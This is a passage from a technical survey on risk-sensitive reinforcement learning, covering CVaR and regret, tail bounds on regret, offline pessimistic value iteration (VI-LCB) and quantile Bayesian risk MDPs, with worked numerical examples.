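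Low regret also does not guarantee any minimum CVaR, because regret measures only the gap to the best policy. If that policy has a CVaR of 0.1, a learner with no regret plays policies with a CVaR of 0.1.

### Whose losses?

A learner with no regret can still have a lower CVaR across all its episodes than any policy it uses. Suppose policy A always returns 0.5, and policy B returns 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise. At tau = 0.1, both have a CVaR of 0.5. If these are the best policies available, a learner that alternates between them has no regret. But across all its episodes, 2.5% of returns are 0 and 50% are 0.5, so the worst tenth averages 0.375.

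The difference arises because the CVaR formula optimizes a single threshold b for a mixture of policies, but a separate b for each policy evaluated on its own. The CVaR of a mixture is therefore at most the average of the separate CVaRs, and often less.

Wang and colleagues note that a uniform mixture of the policies played gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning a near-optimal policy with high probability. The guarantee holds if the user draws one of the policies at random, keeps it, and judges it by its own CVaR. It can fail if the user judges the mixture as a single policy, as the 0.375 shows. For the mean, both ways of judging the mixture give the same number.

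Someone who bears the total loss over many episodes faces another kind of risk. Over 1,000 episodes, the risky arm earns about 950, and even the worst tenth of runs average about 938. Policy A earns exactly 500. Per-episode CVaR is the same for both because it doesn't account for good and bad luck cancelling out over many episodes. That makes sense if each episode happens to a different patient, but it is far too cautious for an insurer who pays for all of them.

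### When a whole run goes wrong

Regret is random because it depends on the data the learner sees. Its average can be small even when a few runs have very large regret. For example, if a learner has a 1/K chance of abandoning the best arm early, that mistake may add regret proportional to K in those runs but only a constant to the expected regret. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) cites a finding by Fan and Glynn that bandit algorithms tuned to minimize expected regret can have extremely heavy-tailed regret.

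Khodadadian and Moharrami bound the probability of large regret for a version of UCBVI. The objective is the expected return, with rewards of up to 1 per step. They assume that in every state, each action is either optimal or worse than the best one by at least some positive gap. Where the usual bonus contains the logarithm of K, theirs contains μK^a, where μ is a positive constant and the user picks an exponent a between 0 and 1. For x above H + m,

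P(regret ≥ x) ≤ exp( −3(x − H − m)² / (4H(H + 1)(2H + 1)K) ) + SAHK·exp(−2μK^a),

with m = 128·H³SA·(0.35·S + μK^a)/gap.

The first term falls as quickly as the tail of a normal distribution once the regret exceeds the baseline m. The second covers runs in which the estimated model is badly wrong, and it does not depend on x. A larger a makes such runs rarer but raises the baseline. The table uses three states, three actions, five steps, a gap of 0.5, μ = 1 and ten billion episodes, so the regret can't exceed 50 billion:

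| Exponent a | Baseline m | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 million | above 1, so no guarantee |
| 0.15 | 9.4 million | 2 × 10^−16 |
| 0.25 | 91 million | 10^−263 |
| 0.5 | 29 billion | below 10^−86,000 |

At a = 0.15, the chance that regret exceeds 22 million, or 0.002 per episode, is below 10^−15. Raising a to 0.5 multiplies the baseline by about 3,000 to protect against events too unlikely to expect in practice.

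The proof does not apply directly to CVaR, because the gap between actions can shrink to zero once the state includes a budget. In the planning example where the gamble pays 0.6, the two actions are almost equally good when the budget is close to 0.5, so the gap has no positive lower bound that holds at every budget.

### The CVaR of the regret

*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* studies the average regret over the worst fraction p of runs, with regret again measured in expected return. "Bayesian" means that the MDP is drawn from a prior distribution before each run, and the bounds are for the least favourable prior.

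The upper bound follows from an ordinary regret guarantee in one step. Suppose regret exceeds B with probability at most δ. Since it can never exceed KH, its average over the worst fraction p of runs is at most

B + KH·δ/p.

Setting δ = p/(KH) makes the second term equal to 1. This increases B only slightly, because δ appears in the bound only inside logarithms. For UCBVI with a Bernstein bonus, the leading term is then of order H√(SAK)·log(1/p), leaving out other logarithms. The paper also proves a lower bound of order H√(AK·log(1/p)) for p below 1/4 and enough episodes, using problems with three states.

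The same step works for the CVaR regret bound that Wang and colleagues prove for CVaR-UCBVI. If returns are normalised and δ = p/K, the step gives a bound on the average CVaR regret over the worst fraction p of runs, and this bound differs from the original only in its logarithms.

Protecting against bad runs is therefore much easier than protecting against bad returns. Moving from the worst tenth of runs to the worst thousandth triples log(1/p), while moving tau from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the lower bound on CVaR regret by ten. Widening the bonuses slightly makes a learner less likely to draw wrong conclusions from misleading data, but the learner can't make rare returns occur more often.

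### Why pessimism suits fixed data

In many real tasks, experiments are unsafe, illegal or costly, as Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. A hospital may have thousands of treatment records but no permission to try new treatments at random. Learning from such records alone is called offline reinforcement learning.

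Chen and colleagues use an example with two arms to show why trusting the estimates can fail. The arms have mean rewards of 1 and 0, and each observation has normal noise with variance 1. The data contain N − 1 observations of the good arm and one of the bad arm. A learner that picks the arm with the higher average picks the bad arm with probability at least 0.075, however large N is, because the bad arm's only observation can be high by chance.

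To fix this, the learner subtracts a penalty from each average and picks the arm with the highest result. With 1,000 observations and the penalty that Chen and colleagues use at δ = 0.05, the single observation would have to exceed about 4.1 to mislead the learner, which happens in about 2 of every 100,000 datasets.

If every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, then

true value of the best arm ≤ its estimate − its penalty + 2 × its penalty ≤ true value of the chosen arm + 2 × the *best* arm's penalty.

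The second inequality holds because the chosen arm has the highest penalised estimate, and that estimate is no higher than the arm's true value. An optimistic learner's loss is at most twice the bonus of the arm it plays, and that bonus shrinks as it keeps playing the arm. Offline, the loss instead depends on how much data exist about the best arm, and poor data about bad arms do not increase it.

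### VI-LCB

Value iteration with a lower confidence bound (VI-LCB) extends this idea to MDPs with expected return as the objective. It estimates the transition probabilities from the data, then works backwards from the last step, computing for each state and action

Q_h(s, a) = max{ r + estimated average of V_{h+1}(s′) − penalty, 0 },

where V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. It recommends the action with the highest Q-value at each step. The Bernstein penalty is, up to constants and logarithms,

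√(v/N) + H/N,

where v is the variance of the next state's estimated value and N is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state and step. This is the familiar online bonus with its sign reversed. An action that never appears gets the lowest possible value, whereas UCBVI would give it the highest.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Let C* be the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the best policy reaches a state-action pair and how often the policy that produced the data does. If an expert produced the data, C* is close to 1. With rewards of up to 1 per step, Chen and colleagues report that a variant of VI-LCB finds a policy within ε of the best mean return, with high probability, from about

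H³SC*/ε² episodes,

up to constants and logarithms. This is the best possible order, and it holds for every ε up to H, with no waiting period.

This formula does not include the number of actions. Chi and colleagues give SAH³/ε² episodes for the online algorithm MVP, so an offline learner with expert data can need fewer. With poor data, the offline learner can need an impractical number of episodes. In the earlier example that requires 20 correct choices in a row, data from random choices give a C* of about a million.

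Yin and colleagues list stronger coverage assumptions that other papers use, such as requiring data on every reachable state and action. They describe coverage of a single optimal policy as arguably the weakest assumption that allows accurate learning. VI-LCB doesn't need C* as an input, but a user can't compute C* because it depends on the unknown best policy.

VI-LCB gives the user a guarantee that a regret bound does not. Chen and colleagues prove that, for discounted problems, the value it calculates is, with high probability, no higher than the true value of the policy it recommends. A hospital could therefore set a minimum and decline to deploy any policy whose calculated value falls below it. But the guarantee covers only the mean return, so a policy with a mean of 0.9 may still return 0 in a tenth of episodes.

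### Pessimism about CVaR and the quantile

For CVaR, a pessimistic learner has to *overestimate* the shortfall, so it adds the penalty where CVaR-UCBVI subtracts it. The offline penalty must also cover the error at every threshold b, because the learner maximises over b and tends to pick a threshold where the shortfall looks small by chance. This is harder than the online case, where the shortfall estimate has to be optimistic only at the best b.

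In the one-step problem, the CVaR inequality of Wang and colleagues already does this, because it bounds the error of the observed CVaR after the maximisation. The learner can subtract that bound from each arm's observed CVaR and pick the arm with the highest result. The two-arm argument above then gives a loss of order √(C*/(tau·N)), where N is the total number of observations and C* is one divided by the best arm's share of them. The loss depends on tau in the same way as in the online problem.

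For longer episodes, the natural counterpart of VI-LCB is the budget method with a penalty added to the estimated shortfall V̂. If V̂ is at least the true expected shortfall of the recommended policy, then b − V̂(b)/tau is a lower bound on that policy's CVaR. The data would not have to cover every budget, since the budget doesn't affect the transition probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove their theorems for online learning. For fixed data, they refer to Urpí and colleagues (2021) on offline learning with risk measures, and to research on distributional robustness, where the policy is chosen for the worst case among a set of plausible models.

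A learner can compute a lower bound on an arm's quantile by counting observations, but the bound may be very low. Suppose tau = 0.05 and an arm returns 0 with probability 0.04 and 1 otherwise, so its 0.05-quantile is 1. With 1,000 observations, the Kullback–Leibler method of Torossian and colleagues uses the observed quantile at level 0.022 as the lower bound. About 4% of the observations are zeros, so the lower bound is 0, and a pessimistic learner would prefer an arm that always returns 0.3. With the Bernstein version, the lower bound rises to 1 only after more than 10,000 observations. The lower bound is valid for any distribution, but how close the chosen arm comes to the best quantile depends on the plateau width, as it does in online learning.

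Learning with entropic risk still requires exponentially many samples when the agent cannot explore. If whoever collected the data knew nothing about the MDP, an agent with a simulator could have generated the same data itself. Mortensen and Talebi's exponential lower bound for the discounted version in which the agent re-applies entropic risk at every step therefore applies to such data too.

### A quantile over models instead of returns

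A paper can maximise a quantile without being about the quantile of the return. In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) take a quantile over the learner's uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Their learner keeps a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of probabilities is given the data. Its recursion is

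V(s) = max over actions a of { r + γ · q-quantile of the average of V(s′) },

where γ is the discount factor. For each plausible set of transition probabilities, the learner averages over next states as usual. It then takes the q-quantile of those averages across the posterior.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the learner starts out considering every success probability equally likely. Leaving out the discount, the table compares its valuation with the quantile of the return when the true success probability is 0.8:

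| Level q | Valuation after 8 successes in 10 tries | Valuation after 800 in 1,000 | q-quantile of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1 |

With more data, the valuations at all levels approach the mean, 0.8, but the quantile of the return does not change. If a guaranteed 0.7 is also available, a learner at q = 0.1 takes it after ten tries but prefers the risky action after 1,000. An agent that maximises the 0.1-quantile of the *return* takes the guaranteed 0.7 however much data it has. Song and colleagues likewise distinguish their work from research on safe exploration, where the danger comes from the environment and more data won't remove it.

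They prove that for a fixed policy and many observations, the quantile shifts the valuation of a state by an average of about

z·√(v/N),

where z is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution, v is the variance of the next state's value and N is the number of visits. This has the form of the main term in a Bernstein bonus. It is positive for q above 1/2, which gives optimism, and negative for q below 1/2, which gives pessimism. A Bernstein bonus with its logarithm set to 10 corresponds to a q of about 0.999996.

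A low q also gives a lower bound on the policy's expected return, but q has to be very low. In a 20-state MDP, the learner needs q = 0.0053 for a 90% posterior probability that the policy does at least as well as its valuation from every state.

Song and colleagues want a learner that is cautious at first and explores later, so their algorithm, AQ-BRMDP, changes q over time. In round k it uses

q = max{ 1 − δ · (visits to the pair / average visits per pair) · log(2k)/√k, a minimum level }.

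With δ = 1 and a minimum of 0.2, a state-action pair with an average number of visits gets q = 0.2 in round 10, 0.47 in round 100 and 0.90 in round 10,000. A pair with a tenth of the average visits gets q = 0.91 in round 10, so at this setting the early caution mostly applies to actions the learner has tried fairly often. A larger δ extends the caution to rarely tried actions, but it also increases a regret term that is proportional to δ.

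Over T steps, the expected regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)² if δ = 1/√(SA) and T is large enough. With 16 states and 4 actions, this δ keeps q at 0.87 or higher for a state-action pair with an average number of visits, so the agent has almost no early caution. Song and colleagues recommend this δ only when early robustness is not a priority.

In the AQ-BRMDP experiments on a ten-state version of RiverSwim, learners with q fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. AQ-BRMDP reached the distant reward more often and had lower regret than posterior sampling, a method that draws one plausible model at random and acts on it. On a frozen lake with a shortcut that leads into a hole 70% or 90% of the time, a more cautious fixed q of 0.3 generally gave lower regret than 0.5, but lowering q to 0.1 sometimes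 increased the regret again.
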